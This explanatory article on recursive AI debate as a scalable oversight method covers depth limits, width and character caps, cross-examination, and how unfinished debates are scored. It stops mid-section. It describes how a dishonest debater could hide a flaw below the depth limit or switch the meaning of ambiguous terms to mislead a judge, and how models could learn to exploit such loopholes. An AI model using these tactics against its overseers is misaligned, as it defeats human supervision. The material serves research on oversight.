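# Depth limits and truncation rules in recursive AI debate

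## Recursive debate and why it needs limits

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer alone. Two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right, and a judge, usually a human who knows less about the question than either system, decides which one won. In the recursive form, each round focuses on one disputed subclaim from the previous round, until the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to check. Real debates cannot continue forever, so a practical format caps the number of rounds and needs a rule for naming a winner if the debate reaches the cap before the judge can check the remaining claim.

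Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced AI debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Training on human ratings works as long as people can recognize a good output. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for cases where an answer contains a flaw too subtle for the rater to find. A second system could point out the flaw, but the rater may be unable to tell whether the alleged flaw is real, so the first system should get to reply, and the exchange becomes a debate. The proposal rests on the claim that in debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

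*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Such an agent might compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analyze whichever looks most surprising. Even an expert would struggle to judge the full output directly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues) warns that human feedback may become hard to use once AI systems match or exceed people on a wide range of tasks.

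Debate is mainly a way to train models, and secondarily a way to settle a particular question. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, explained the difference in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan. A single debate gives little reason to trust the winner, because the loser may have missed the relevant criticism. But if developers reward models for winning over many debates, and honest play wins more often, the models should gradually move toward giving correct answers. The rules of the debate are therefore part of the training incentive, and a model can learn to exploit a loophole in the rule about where a debate ends.

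### The argument tree

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the narrowing with software. One system writes a large change to a codebase and a second system reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library, claiming that the library does not behave as the first system assumes. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production environment runs a different version. A human can look up the version number in a minute without having read the code change.

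In the general form of recursive debate, one debater states a claim and a few subclaims that together are supposed to establish it. The opponent objects to one of the subclaims or to the inference from the subclaims to the claim. The first debater can concede the objection or challenge it, which stakes the debate on it. The next round then deals with only one disputed point, chosen according to the rules.

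Any such debate has an underlying argument tree, with the original claim at the top, its subclaims below it, their subclaims below those, and so on. A level is one step down the tree, from a claim to one of its subclaims. The width is the number of subclaims a claim may split into at one level. A leaf is a claim at the bottom that the judge can check directly; in the formal model that Li and colleagues use, a leaf takes exactly one question to the judge. A tree of width q and depth d has q<sup>d</sup> leaves. With four subclaims per claim and five levels, there are 1,024 leaves, and a judge would have to check all of them to verify the whole argument. In a recursive debate, one subclaim is chosen at each of the five levels, and the judge checks only the leaf at the end.

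A single leaf can settle the debate. If the subclaims imply the claim, a false claim must rest on at least one false subclaim. An honest opponent picks that subclaim, which must in turn rest on another false one, and so on down to a leaf that the judge can see is false. If the original claim is true and its defender has broken it down honestly, every subclaim is true, so the opponent finds nothing wrong on any path.

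These two cases correspond to the two properties that theorists try to prove about a debate format. Completeness means that an honest debater defending a true answer wins. Soundness means that a debater defending a false answer loses with at least a stated probability. Soundness is probabilistic because the honest opponent may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. In the OpenAI experiments, Barnes played both sides of a physics question about water squirting from two pipes. She built an argument from the Bernoulli principle that she was fairly sure was wrong, but as the honest debater she could not find the flaw. An opponent who can't find the flaw has to guess which subclaim to attack, then guess again at the next level.

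### Counting primes up to 20

The clearest small example comes from *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. In the experiments, human experts stood in for the AI systems and argued over physics puzzles before judges who did not know the physics. The team illustrated the rules with arithmetic, however. The dishonest debater claims that there are 9 prime numbers up to 20, and the honest debater objects that there are 8.

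| Round | Range in dispute | Dishonest claim | Honest objection | Primes in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 20 | 9 | 8 | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 |
| 2 | up to 10 | 5 | 4 | 2, 3, 5, 7 |
| 3 | above 5, up to 10 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

There are four primes between 10 and 20. If the dishonest debater counts those correctly, the extra prime must be in the lower half. So the second round is about the numbers up to 10, where the dishonest debater claims 5 primes and the honest one claims 4. The third round is about the numbers between 5 and 10, where the dishonest debater claims 2 primes and the honest one claims 1. The judge can now check five numbers: 6, 8 and 10 are even, 9 is three times three, and 7 is prime. The honest debater wins this round and therefore the whole debate, without the judge having to count all the primes up to 20.

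The word "between" is ambiguous in this example. Since 5 is itself a prime, the dishonest debater could try to count it twice, once among the numbers up to 5 and once among the numbers between 5 and 10. The honest debater can prevent this through cross-examination, which means questioning a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, before the opponent knew which part of the argument would be attacked. The copy answers that "between 5 and 10" means greater than 5 and at most 10, which makes the claim of two primes false. If the copy had included 5, the claim would have been true, but the two ranges would have overlapped and their counts would not have added up to the number of primes up to 10. The honest debater would then have attacked the addition.

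Irving and colleagues had already described an abstract version of this procedure. One debater states how many primes are in a range and how many are in its lower half. The opponent says which half contains the lie, and the two repeat this on that half until a single number remains. Each step halves the range, so the first million numbers take only about twenty steps. The judge adds and subtracts along the way and tests one number for primality at the end.

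### When to stop, and who wins

Unlike repeatedly halving a range of whole numbers, breaking down an argument in ordinary language has no guaranteed end. For example, a subclaim about whether a historical source is reliable can lead to a further claim about the author's motives, which may be no easier to check.

The judge budget is also limited. It is the reading, time or number of checks that the judge can devote to a debate. Barnes and colleagues allowed judges at most 10 minutes to read a debate and decide, and wanted them to find the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time. Recursion saves time because the judge concentrates on the final round. But the judge may still have to read earlier rounds to understand the dispute, because the final claims use terms introduced there and claims tend to become ambiguous out of context. In one of Barnes and colleagues' physics debates, for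 example, "the displacement due to the iceberg" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice together with an air bubble inside it, and the answer could depend on which was meant. Irving and colleagues also worried that in a debate of 100 statements, a person might be able to follow only three at a time.

"AI safety via debate" mentioned a limit on the number of statements but also described a more natural ending, in which one side resigns once it no longer believes another statement would change the judge's mind. The proposal specifically avoided stopping the debate when the judge felt ready to decide. In its example, two systems debate whether to vacation in Alaska or Bali. The judge prefers Bali until one debater points out that the passport will not arrive in time, and then prefers Alaska until the other mentions expedited passport service. The judge could have felt sure at each of those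 points and been wrong.

Resignation is hard to rely on, however. In a zero-sum game, a losing debater has no reason to resign if another objection offers even a small chance of winning. Barnes and colleagues therefore set a depth limit, the maximum number of levels the debate may descend, and reduced it by one with each new round.

A debate format with a depth limit needs two separate rules. The stopping rule determines when the recursion ends. In the OpenAI rules, this happens when the limit reaches zero or no challenged objection remains, whichever comes first. The verdict rule then determines who wins or what score each side gets. In the OpenAI rules, the judge looks at the final round and decides whether the claim together with the objection is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. A designer could keep this stopping rule and use a quite different verdict rule.

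The difference matters most under truncation, which means ending the recursion at a claim that is not yet a leaf. Suppose two debaters disagree by one about the number of primes among the first million numbers, and the rules allow three halvings. The debate ends with a dispute over a range of 125,000 numbers, too many for the judge to check by hand. The stopping rule does not determine who wins, so the debate also needs a rule for that. If the rules favor the defender, a debater can win with a false answer by keeping its flaw below the depth limit, which damages soundness. If they favor the challenger, true answers that need a long defense will lose, which damages completeness.

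### Depth is not length

The depth of a debate is the number of levels it descends, and its length is the number of speeches the debaters make. People easily confuse the two because they increase together in a simple recursive debate, but a long debate may never descend at all.

The first debate experiment, by Irving and colleagues, had no recursion. Two programs argued over which digit appeared in a handwritten image that the judge, a small neural network, could not see. Each program named a digit, and then the two took turns revealing one pixel at a time, up to a total of four or six. Every pixel bore on the original question and none opened a subclaim, so even a debate with six moves had a depth of zero. The judge's accuracy was 59.4 percent when it saw six pixels chosen at random and 88.9 percent when the debaters chose them, so extra moves can help a judge without any recursion.

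Longer debates helped much less when people argued in plain language. Barnes and colleagues' early debates had no recursive structure, and the dishonest debater could usually avoid being pinned down. When asked whether the water level would stay the same if an iceberg had frozen unevenly, one dishonest debater claimed not to understand the question and asked another in return. Debaters also tended to repeat their most persuasive points in slightly different words. Smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate still could not reliably pick the right side, and this failure led the team to restrict each round to a single point.

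A very long argument may need little depth. As Irving and colleagues observed, long arguments are usually long because they cover many branches, and a debate follows only one. Even a single chain of steps can become a shallow tree if the debater states the conclusion of the first half and lets the opponent choose which half to dispute. Repeating this reduces a chain of 1,000 steps to about ten levels. But someone must be able to state each halfway conclusion in terms the judge can follow. This is easy for a running count of primes, but much harder for a proof thousands of pages long in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied.

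## Depth limits: what they count and where they are set

The depth limit, D, is a whole number that caps how many times a debate can descend from a claim to one of its subclaims. It does not restrict how many subclaims a debater lists or how many objections the opponent raises. A debate with a limit of 0 stays on the original claim, while one with a limit of 3 can reach a subclaim of a subclaim of a subclaim.

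For some problems, the people who run a debate can set the depth limit by calculating how many levels separate the question from something the judge can check. When no such calculation exists, they pick a number that fits the time the judge has. Most of the theory of debate deals with calculated limits, but arguments in ordinary language rarely allow the calculation.

### The counter in the OpenAI rules

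The rules that Barnes and colleagues wrote at OpenAI in 2019 treat the depth limit as a counter that starts at D. In every round, both debaters argue and object, and while the counter is above 0, each can also concede or challenge the other's objections. Conceding adds the objection to the debater's own argument and does not lower the counter. If any objections are challenged, one becomes the subject of a new round, and the counter drops by 1. In a round that starts with the counter at 0, the debaters argue and object but cannot concede or challenge, and the case then goes to the judge.

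A limit of D allows at most D + 1 rounds, because the first round doesn't use a level. The debate about the primes up to 20 had three rounds, so it needed a limit of at least 2. With a limit of 1, the judge would have had to decide after the second round and count the primes among ten numbers. With a limit of 0, the judge would have had to check all twenty. A debate can end before it reaches the limit if the debaters concede every objection.

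The counter follows a single path down the argument tree. If there are three challenged objections, the debate continues with one of them and never returns to the other two, because whoever wins the new round wins the whole debate. Barnes and colleagues did not settle how to choose that objection, so to be cautious they let the dishonest debater choose.

Cross-examination does not lower the counter, because it takes place outside the main debate. A debater can ask the same question around ten times without using up a level, and show the judge just one of the answers.

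The rules set exact limits on the text in each round, but they give no value for D.

### Halving a computation

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, describe a protocol in which the problem determines the depth. The debaters disagree about the result of a computation in which a machine follows fixed instructions for T steps. Debater A claims that it ends with the answer "yes", and debater B disputes this. The machine can represent a set of instructions in ordinary language, and a single step can include a question to a human.

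The debaters argue about the machine's states. A state is a complete snapshot of the machine's memory and its place in the instructions at one moment. Each round has the same moves:

1. A starts the round committed to a claim that the machine gets from one given state to another in t steps.
2. A states what the machine looks like halfway, after t/2 steps.
3. B says which half is false, the one before the midpoint or the one after it.
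4. The next round is about that half only, so t is now half as large.

After about log<sub>2</sub> T rounds, a single step remains. The judge checks that every state A gave is a possible state of the machine, and that the last two states are one correct step apart.

Suppose the machine runs for 1,000,000 steps and A's account goes wrong just after step 700,000. In the first round, A correctly gives the state at step 500,000, so B says the second half is false. In the second round, A gives a wrong state for step 750,000, and B says the stretch from 500,000 to 750,000 is false. In the third round, A gives the correct state at step 625,000, and B points to the stretch from 625,000 to 750,000. They continue until they disagree about one step.

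If A's claim about a stretch is false, at least one half of it is false, whatever state A gives for the midpoint. B can find a false half by running the machine from the start of the stretch to the midpoint. The first half is false if the result differs from A's state, and otherwise the second half is. Each of these runs is half as long as the one before, so together they take B about as much computation as running the whole machine once. An honest A also needs only one run, recording the states along the way, and then no choice by B can lead to a false step.

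Narrowing a dispute over a million steps to a single step takes 20 halvings, since 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576. If the rules truncate the debate after 10 halvings, A and B are still arguing about roughly 977 steps. The judge knows only that A says the machine gets from one state to another in those steps and that B says it doesn't. The judge might be able to rerun the steps if they are mechanical, but if each one calls for a minute of human judgment, checking them all would take more than 16 hours.

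The required depth also depends on how many steps the judge can check. If the judge can check b steps, the limit must be at least log<sub>2</sub>(T/b). In this example, a judge with ten minutes who needs one minute per step can check ten steps. A limit of 17 levels is enough because it leaves about 8 steps in dispute, while 16 levels would leave about 15.

In this setting, overestimating T adds few rounds. A computation a thousand times longer needs only ten more, so a limit of 30 covers a billion steps. But if the limit is too low, every missing level doubles the amount the judge has to check.

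### When halving does not work

Even when T is known, the halving protocol can fail if nobody can describe the midpoint exactly. The judge has to read every state that A gives, but Barnes and colleagues considered a machine whose memory is larger than everything the judge can read, so a debater can describe its states only loosely. In the first round, the two ends of the computation are still exact, so the honest debater can ask about a single bit of the midpoint and learn from the answer which half to attack. After two rounds, the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch may all be loose descriptions. Many exact versions of the middle can fit the start, and many others can fit the end, even if no version fits both. The honest debater then knows there is an error but cannot tell which half contains it.

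Irving and colleagues noted that halving works only for deterministic processes, which always produce the same result from the same start. If each step of a simulation includes random noise, a dishonest debater can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. The judge would not detect this, because they check only one step.

For computations that rely on uncertain human judgments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore replaced halving with T rounds, one for each step. In each round, A states the probability that the computation's next bit is 1, and the two debaters draw the bit together so that neither controls the outcome. B can stop the debate at any round by claiming that A's probability is wrong, and the judge then checks only that probability. A million-step computation may take a million rounds, but the debate never recurses into subclaims.

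Cross-examination can also remove the need for depth. In another version of the 2023 protocol, A writes out the entire record of the computation, and B names one place where the record is wrong. The judge reads only the few entries relevant to that place. One exchange is enough whether the computation has a thousand steps or a billion. The required depth therefore depends on both the problem and the debate format.

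### What the 2018 result assumes about length

Irving and colleagues define their general debate game to end after n statements. The best-known theoretical result about debate depends on how n scales with the size of the question.

The result replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. With no statements, the judge can answer only questions that such an algorithm could solve alone. With one statement, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. With two, the first debater needs a statement that holds up against every possible reply. Each additional statement moves the game one level up the polynomial hierarchy, an ordered series of problem classes.

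If n is a constant, the game stays on one rung of the ladder. If n can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. Researchers generally believe that PSPACE contains problems beyond every rung, but nobody has proved it.

Prime counting shows why the length of the debate has to grow with the length of the input. A dispute over the primes up to a million, a 20-bit number, takes about 20 halvings. A 40-bit number can be as large as about a trillion, and the dispute then needs 40 halvings. If the rules allowed only 20 in both cases, the second debate would end with about a million numbers still in dispute. The debate grows only in proportion to the number's length, even though the amount to check grows exponentially.

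The PSPACE result therefore assumes that someone can choose the length of the debate after seeing the kind of problem and the size of the question. It also assumes that the debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Even as an analogy, it does not support using the same small limit for every question.

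### Depth as an input to the protocol

The more recent theoretical protocols also fix the depth before the debate starts. In prover-estimator debate, a system called the prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and another called the estimator estimates how likely each answer is to be correct. The prover then picks the subclaim for the next round. The rounds count down from d to 0, and d must be chosen before the debate begins because the size of the prover's first reward depends on it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get the depth by repeatedly halving the number of steps needed to verify a proof, until a claim at level 0 covers one step. A claim at level k covers 2<sup>k</sup> steps, so a claim at level 10 covers 1,024.

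Li and colleagues also make the depth limit d an input that all parties know. In their protocol, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, with a higher probability of picking subclaims that matter more to the main claim. The first debater usually constructs the argument tree during the debate, but the tree's depth is fixed from the start. In the standard setting, d grows with the logarithm of the question's size.

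Truncation cannot happen in this model, because every claim at level 0 is a leaf by definition. Li and colleagues prove that an honest debater with a true answer can always win, but only if a suitable tree of depth d exists. If the shortest honest argument needs d + 1 levels, the proof does not apply.

| Format | What counts as a level | Cap | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rules, 2019 | A new round about one challenged objection | D levels, so at most D + 1 rounds; no value given | The debaters, who need it to know whether they can still challenge |
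| General debate game, 2018 | No fixed meaning; the cap counts statements | n statements, growing polynomially with the question in the PSPACE result | Everyone |
| Halving protocol, 2023 | One halving of the disputed stretch | About log<sub>2</sub> T | Everyone, since T is part of the problem |
| Step-by-step protocol, 2023 | None; each round adds one step of the computation | T rounds, or fewer if B stops the debate | Everyone |
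| Cross-examination version, 2023 | None; B points to one place in a full record | One exchange | Everyone |
| Prover-estimator debate, 2025 | One subclaim that the prover picks | d, or log<sub>2</sub> T with halving | Everyone |
| Random choice of subclaim, 2026 | One subclaim that the second debater draws | d, usually logarithmic in the question's size | Everyone |

### Questions with no known depth

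Arguments in ordinary language have no T. One puzzle that Barnes and colleagues used, from the book *Thinking Physics*, is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The question is less than 30 words long, but its length doesn't indicate how many levels a debate about it will need.

A debater might argue that the water level stays the same as the ice melts because a floating object displaces its own weight in water. If the judge knows that principle, the debate can move on to the air bubble. If not, the debaters may first have to argue about the principle itself. They may then disagree about what "weight" means, since air holds the ice cube up a little and so makes it press down with slightly less force than gravity exerts on it. The number of levels of debate depends on what the judge already knows, how the first debater breaks down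 the argument, and which points the opponent attacks, none of which is known when the debate starts.

A policy question is no easier. A debate about whether rent control reduces the housing supply might narrow to one study of one city. The debate could end with a figure that the judge can look up, or it could go on to ask whether the city was typical, whether the researchers chose a fair comparison, and what would make a comparison fair.

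A generous depth limit works for debates about computations because each level halves the remaining computation. When the debate is about claims in ordinary language, doubling the limit might bring it to a simple fact, or might only produce twice as many disputed claims.

For some questions, even the experts don't have an argument to break down. Barnes and colleagues tried a question about the strange behavior of slinkies, the coiled spring toys. Videos clearly showed what happens, but neither the debaters nor the researchers could easily find a convincing explanation for it. The team decided to avoid such questions.

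One way to get a T for ordinary language is to make a debater write down every step. In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. An AI system follows a plan to search for studies, drop those with clear flaws, keep only randomized trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks, and then analyze the results. It records the evidence for each decision. The record has a definite number of steps, and the opponent can challenge any of them.

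But this number covers only the steps of the plan. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw counts as one step, even though two experts could argue about it for hours. The protocol sends that question directly to human raters. If A said there was a 75 percent chance that a person would find the study flawed, A wins when the share of raters who find it flawed is close enough to 75 percent. This is reasonable if ordinary raters can recognize the flaw. If they can't, the step needs its own debate, whose depth is again unknown. Writing out the whole argument also takes a lot of work. In their later work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a significant sacrifice, because recursive debate is supposed to let the debaters spell out only the disputed part.

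### Choosing a number anyway

Without a T, whoever sets the limit usually has to start from the judge's time. If the judge has ten minutes and each round takes two minutes to read, there is time for five rounds, which means a depth limit of 4. Four levels may be too few for the question, because this calculation is based only on the judge's time.

Trial debates can provide some evidence about where to set the limit. Irving and colleagues suggested asking judges for their opinion at different points in a debate. If judges are still changing their minds at the end, the debate is too short or the method isn't working. If their opinions settle early, a lower limit may be enough, though a settled opinion can still be wrong.

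Trials with cooperative debaters can also make arguments look shallower than they are. Irving and colleagues note that professional games of Go rarely last more than 400 moves, but researchers have constructed artificial games that last more than 10<sup>47</sup>. A limit based on professional games would work well only until a player wanted to exceed it. Similarly, suppose nine out of ten paths through a debate reach a checkable claim within four levels and the tenth takes nine levels. A limit of five would look safe in most trials, but under the OpenAI rules the dishonest debater can choose which objection to pursue and could take the long path every time. The limit has to cover the deepest path that a debater can force, which may be much deeper than the average one.

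A very high limit does not solve the problem either, because a losing debater has good reason to keep challenging until the debate reaches it. The judge then has more rounds to read, and an honest debater who cannot find the error has more chances to guess wrong. Whoever sets the limit should therefore expect some debates to reach it with the dispute still open and decide before the first round how to score them.

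## Limits on subclaims and text at each level

How much a judge has to read depends on the depth limit, the width (the number of subclaims per claim), and how much text the debaters can use to state the subclaims.

Designers have to choose width and depth together. A tree of width q and depth d has q<sup>d</sup> leaves, so an argument with N leaves needs about log N / log q levels. An argument with 1,000,000 leaves needs 20 levels at width 2, 10 at width 4 and 6 at width 10. A format that allows four subclaims per claim and six levels can handle at most 4,096 leaves.

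Wider trees have fewer levels, but the judge sees more subclaims at each one. In a tree of width q with d levels, a single path from top to bottom shows the judge q × d subclaims. For a debate over a million leaves, that is 40 subclaims at width 2, 40 at width 4 and 60 at width 10. The same calculation applies to number systems, where the base multiplied by the number of digits measures the storage a number needs. Quanta Magazine's *How Base 3 Computing Beats Binary* (2024) explains that 3 is the most efficient whole-number base for large numbers. In the million-leaf debate, width 3 takes 13 levels and 39 subclaims, just one fewer than width 2 or 4.

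This count omits the work the judge has to do at each level to figure out what the dispute is now about and which earlier terms it depends on. If that work takes as much effort as reading c extra subclaims, the total for the whole path is d × (q + c). The table shows this total for a million leaves with two made-up values of c.

| Width | Levels | Subclaims on one path | Total cost if c = 2 | Total cost if c = 10 |
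|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 240 |
| 3 | 13 | 39 | 65 | 169 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 60 | 140 |
| 10 | 6 | 60 | 72 | 120 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 306 | 330 |

Of these widths, 4 requires the least total work when context adds little work, and 10 when it adds a lot. Designers of computer menus face a similar choice, because each extra level of a website menu means waiting for another page to load. *menu breadth*, a note on this problem, estimates that the best width is around 60 items when each page takes several seconds to load. However, *Web Page Design* reports an experiment in which people searched less well in deeper websites, but did better with a structure of medium depth and width than with the widest and shallowest one.

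Very wide trees pose an additional problem in debates because a judge may have to decide whether all the subclaims together establish the claim, whereas someone using a menu can ignore every item except the right one. Width also affects how easy errors are to miss, depending on how the subclaims combine.

### The caps in the OpenAI rules

Barnes and colleagues chose a narrow tree with very little text. Each argument has two to four supporting claims, which share a 250-character limit with the claim or objection they support. A debater's objections to the opponent's argument have a separate combined limit of 250 characters. Each cross-examination question or answer can have up to 200 characters. The team had earlier tried debates in which the two sides took turns making free-form statements of up to 350 characters.

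With four supporting claims, five statements share 250 characters, or 50 each. With two supporting claims, each statement gets about 80. "A floating object displaces its weight in water" has 47 characters, so it fits within 50 but leaves no room to add that air also holds the object up slightly.

A full round has about 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words, because both debaters argue and both object. Having one debater argue and the other object would halve this, but Barnes and colleagues had seen that a dishonest debater could break down the problem in a misleading way and then make claims that were individually true. An honest debater who could only attack this argument seemed to do worse than one who presented their own case.

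Even such short rounds add up, since the judge receives all of them in one document. With a depth limit of 5, there can be six rounds and about 1,000 words. A judge who reads 200 words a minute needs five minutes, half of the team's 10-minute maximum. A limit of 10 is enough for a million leaves at width 4, but reading then takes more than nine minutes and leaves almost no time to think. The document is still tiny compared with the whole argument, since a million leaves of 50 characters each would fill about a hundred novels.

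The team aimed for more than 90 percent correct verdicts because it wanted a format that gave honesty a clear, systematic advantage. A small improvement over an unaided judge would not have shown such an advantage and would have taken longer to measure.

### Ambiguity in short claims

Barnes and colleagues found that debaters could rarely describe an unfamiliar concept precisely in so little space. A short claim often had several reasonable meanings, and a dishonest debater could choose whichever one suited the part of the argument under attack.

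In the debate about the iceberg and its air bubble, the dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower in its tub and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. Whether each of the argument's two steps works depends on what "the iceberg" means.

| Meaning of "the iceberg" | "Its displacement increases" | "So the water spills over" |
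|---|---|---|
| The ice and the air inside it | False | Follows from the first step |
| The ice alone | True | Does not follow |

No single meaning of "the iceberg" makes both steps work. But the dishonest debater can say that it meant the ice alone if the honest debater attacks the first step, or the ice and the air if the honest debater attacks the second. Recursion makes this trick easier because each new round deals with only one of the steps, and the judge may not notice that the meaning has changed since the last round.

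"The displacement due to the iceberg" is also ambiguous in other ways. A debater could mean the volume of ice below the waterline, the water that the weight of the ice displaces, or the air that the iceberg displaces. The second amount is larger than the first because it includes the part of the bubble below the waterline.

The honest debater can try to explain the switch to the judge. Barnes and colleagues give an example in which the debater says that the opponent first needed the total displacement to increase, but is now defending only an increase in the displacement due to the ice. Their wording takes about 220 characters, nearly the whole allowance for an argument. They report that such explanations don't work reliably, even though volume and displacement are fairly easy concepts. The judge also can't simply rule against anyone who makes an ambiguous claim, because with so few characters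 the honest debater will make some too.

### Cross-examination and references

The honest debater can use cross-examination to find out what a claim means before deciding which part to attack, as in the prime-counting debate. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks an earlier copy of the opponent whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and air or only to the ice. Asking this takes fewer than 130 characters.

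If the copy says it meant only the ice, the honest debater attacks the conclusion, because the ice can displace more water without the total increasing. If it meant the ice and the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge an answer that contradicts the opponent's current position. If the copy refuses to give a clear answer, the honest debater can rephrase the question and, if the copy is still evasive, quote its reply to the judge. Barnes and colleagues hoped these responses would be enough, but they thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

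The questioning takes none of the judge's time. Ten full-length exchanges would total 4,000 characters, but the judge reads at most 400, from the one exchange that the debater chooses to show. This exchange replaces the debater's argument for that round, so the round grows from about 1,000 to about 1,150 characters. The debaters can therefore discuss the details of a claim at much greater length than the judge could read.

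References save space in a simpler way. A debater can number a piece of text and use the number from then on, as in "(3) implies (4) displaces more water than (5)". The judge can trust that each number stands for exactly the text the debater assigned to it, so a debater can't gradually change the wording of a claim. However, the meaning of those words may still be unclear, and the judge has to remember or look up what each number stands for.

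Developers can save a copy of an AI debater, but human debaters need a substitute for the saved copy. One option is to replay the debate from the round in question whenever an answer surprises the opponent. This requires good faith, because a debater who expects to lose could keep replaying rounds forever. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes another option, in which a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answers questions about it. This gives debaters a reason to write clear notes about what they mean.

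Barnes and colleagues suspected that cross-examination could also make training unstable. It rewards a debater for agreeing with other copies of itself while remaining unpredictable to the copy on the opposing side. They suspected that this game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that both sides would want to stick to.

### Arguments that do not fit

A debater limited to four supporting claims can still make some arguments with more than four parts by grouping the parts. If a proof has twelve cases, the debater can make four claims that cover three cases each, then split each claim into its separate cases at the next level. This uses one extra level but leaves the argument intact, because "cases 1 to 3 hold" is short and means exactly the same as the three separate claims. The limit becomes a problem when no short sentence can replace a group of claims without changing its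 meaning.

If explaining a concept takes more text than the judge can read, at least two interpretations will remain possible whatever the debaters write. Cross-examination helps when one question can settle the meaning. Barnes and colleagues hoped it would also help in harder cases, but they called their argument for this "hand-wavy".

An experiment with film reviews also shows that short claims can lose information. Ought (2020), a research organization, asked experts to make a claim about a review by Roger Ebert and support it with a small tree of subclaims and quotations. Other experts chose quotations as rebuttals. Each judge saw only one step of the tree, usually with 200 characters each of supporting quotations and rebuttals, and rated how likely that step was to be valid. The method accepted the claim only if every step passed. Under the settings the researchers used to study mistakes,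 it accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones out of 49.

Some false claims survived because the evidence against them was spread across the review. One claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Several remarks made this clear, including one that a character had graduated from college, but they could not all fit into a short quotation. In some other cases 300 characters would have been enough, while in others the relevant context was scattered through a text of about 5,000 characters.

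Indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to 6 of the 12 wrong rejections of true claims. For example, a reviewer can show over a whole paragraph that a film is good without any one sentence saying so. The researchers expected larger trees to help, and they might if each part of the paragraph supports the claim independently. But when twelve weak hints are split into four subclaims, each subclaim has to convey how strongly its three hints count together. If the hints are persuasive only as a whole, that information is lost.

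Judges also failed to notice missing evidence, which contributed to 8 of the 9 wrong acceptances. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. They did not show that the politics caused the excitement, which was actually about the film's artistic treatment of history. The expert writing the rebuttal could not point this out because rebuttals could only quote the review.

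This mistake is easier to fix than the other two. The OpenAI rules already allow objections to the overall structure of an argument. Barnes and Christiano later added to every round a question about which answer the subclaims support, and the debate can recurse into that question like any other. Scattered or cumulative evidence remains a problem because the debater still has to fit it into a short statement.

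These counts are only a rough guide to how common each problem is. Ought's staff wrote the claims and built the trees, and their mistakes contributed to 8 of the 12 wrong rejections. William Saunders, one of the researchers, had earlier discussed a related difficulty in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. Iterated distillation and amplification trains an AI system to imitate a person who splits a task among assistants. Saunders thought that when each assistant may see only a small piece of text, working out how to split the task into pieces that small is a hard problem in itself.

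Expert knowledge may be the hardest to split into subclaims. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can often be justifiably 90 percent confident in an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The experts' concepts make the argument short, but they may trust those concepts because of long experience rather than simpler principles. A physicist might reject an approach because similar ones have led to messy calculations. This reason fits into 50 characters, but the physicist may have no subclaims that would let a layperson check it.

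## Who wins when the depth runs out

A verdict rule turns an unfinished debate into a result. In training, the debaters' reward depends on that result, so a good rule has to reward honesty even when the judge can't tell who is right. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett, 2025), each debater only wants to win, and whoever runs the debate looks for a rule that leads to the better decision. The rule's verdict can differ from the judge's own opinion. In Heckett's example, a politician listening to economists could announce that examples from countries with seven letters in their names will count for more. The number of letters is irrelevant to the question, but an economist with more examples to choose from is more likely to have one that fits.

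The prime-counting debate is a simple test of verdict rules. If the depth limit is 1, the debate stops one round early, while the debaters are still arguing about the numbers up to 10. The dishonest debater claims that there are 5 primes, and the honest one objects that there are 4. The ten numbers stand in for a range too large to check, so the judge in this test can't count the primes and thinks 5 and 4 are equally likely. The roles can also be reversed, so that the honest debater claims 4 primes and the dishonest one objects that there are 5. A rule that always favors the objector gives the right verdict when the claim is 5 and the wrong one when the claim is 4.

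### Arbitration in the OpenAI rules

Barnes and colleagues use the term "arbitration" for the judge's decision about the final round. This decision settles the whole debate, so in the test, a verdict about the primes up to 10 also decides whether the winning answer for the number of primes up to 20 is 9 or 8.

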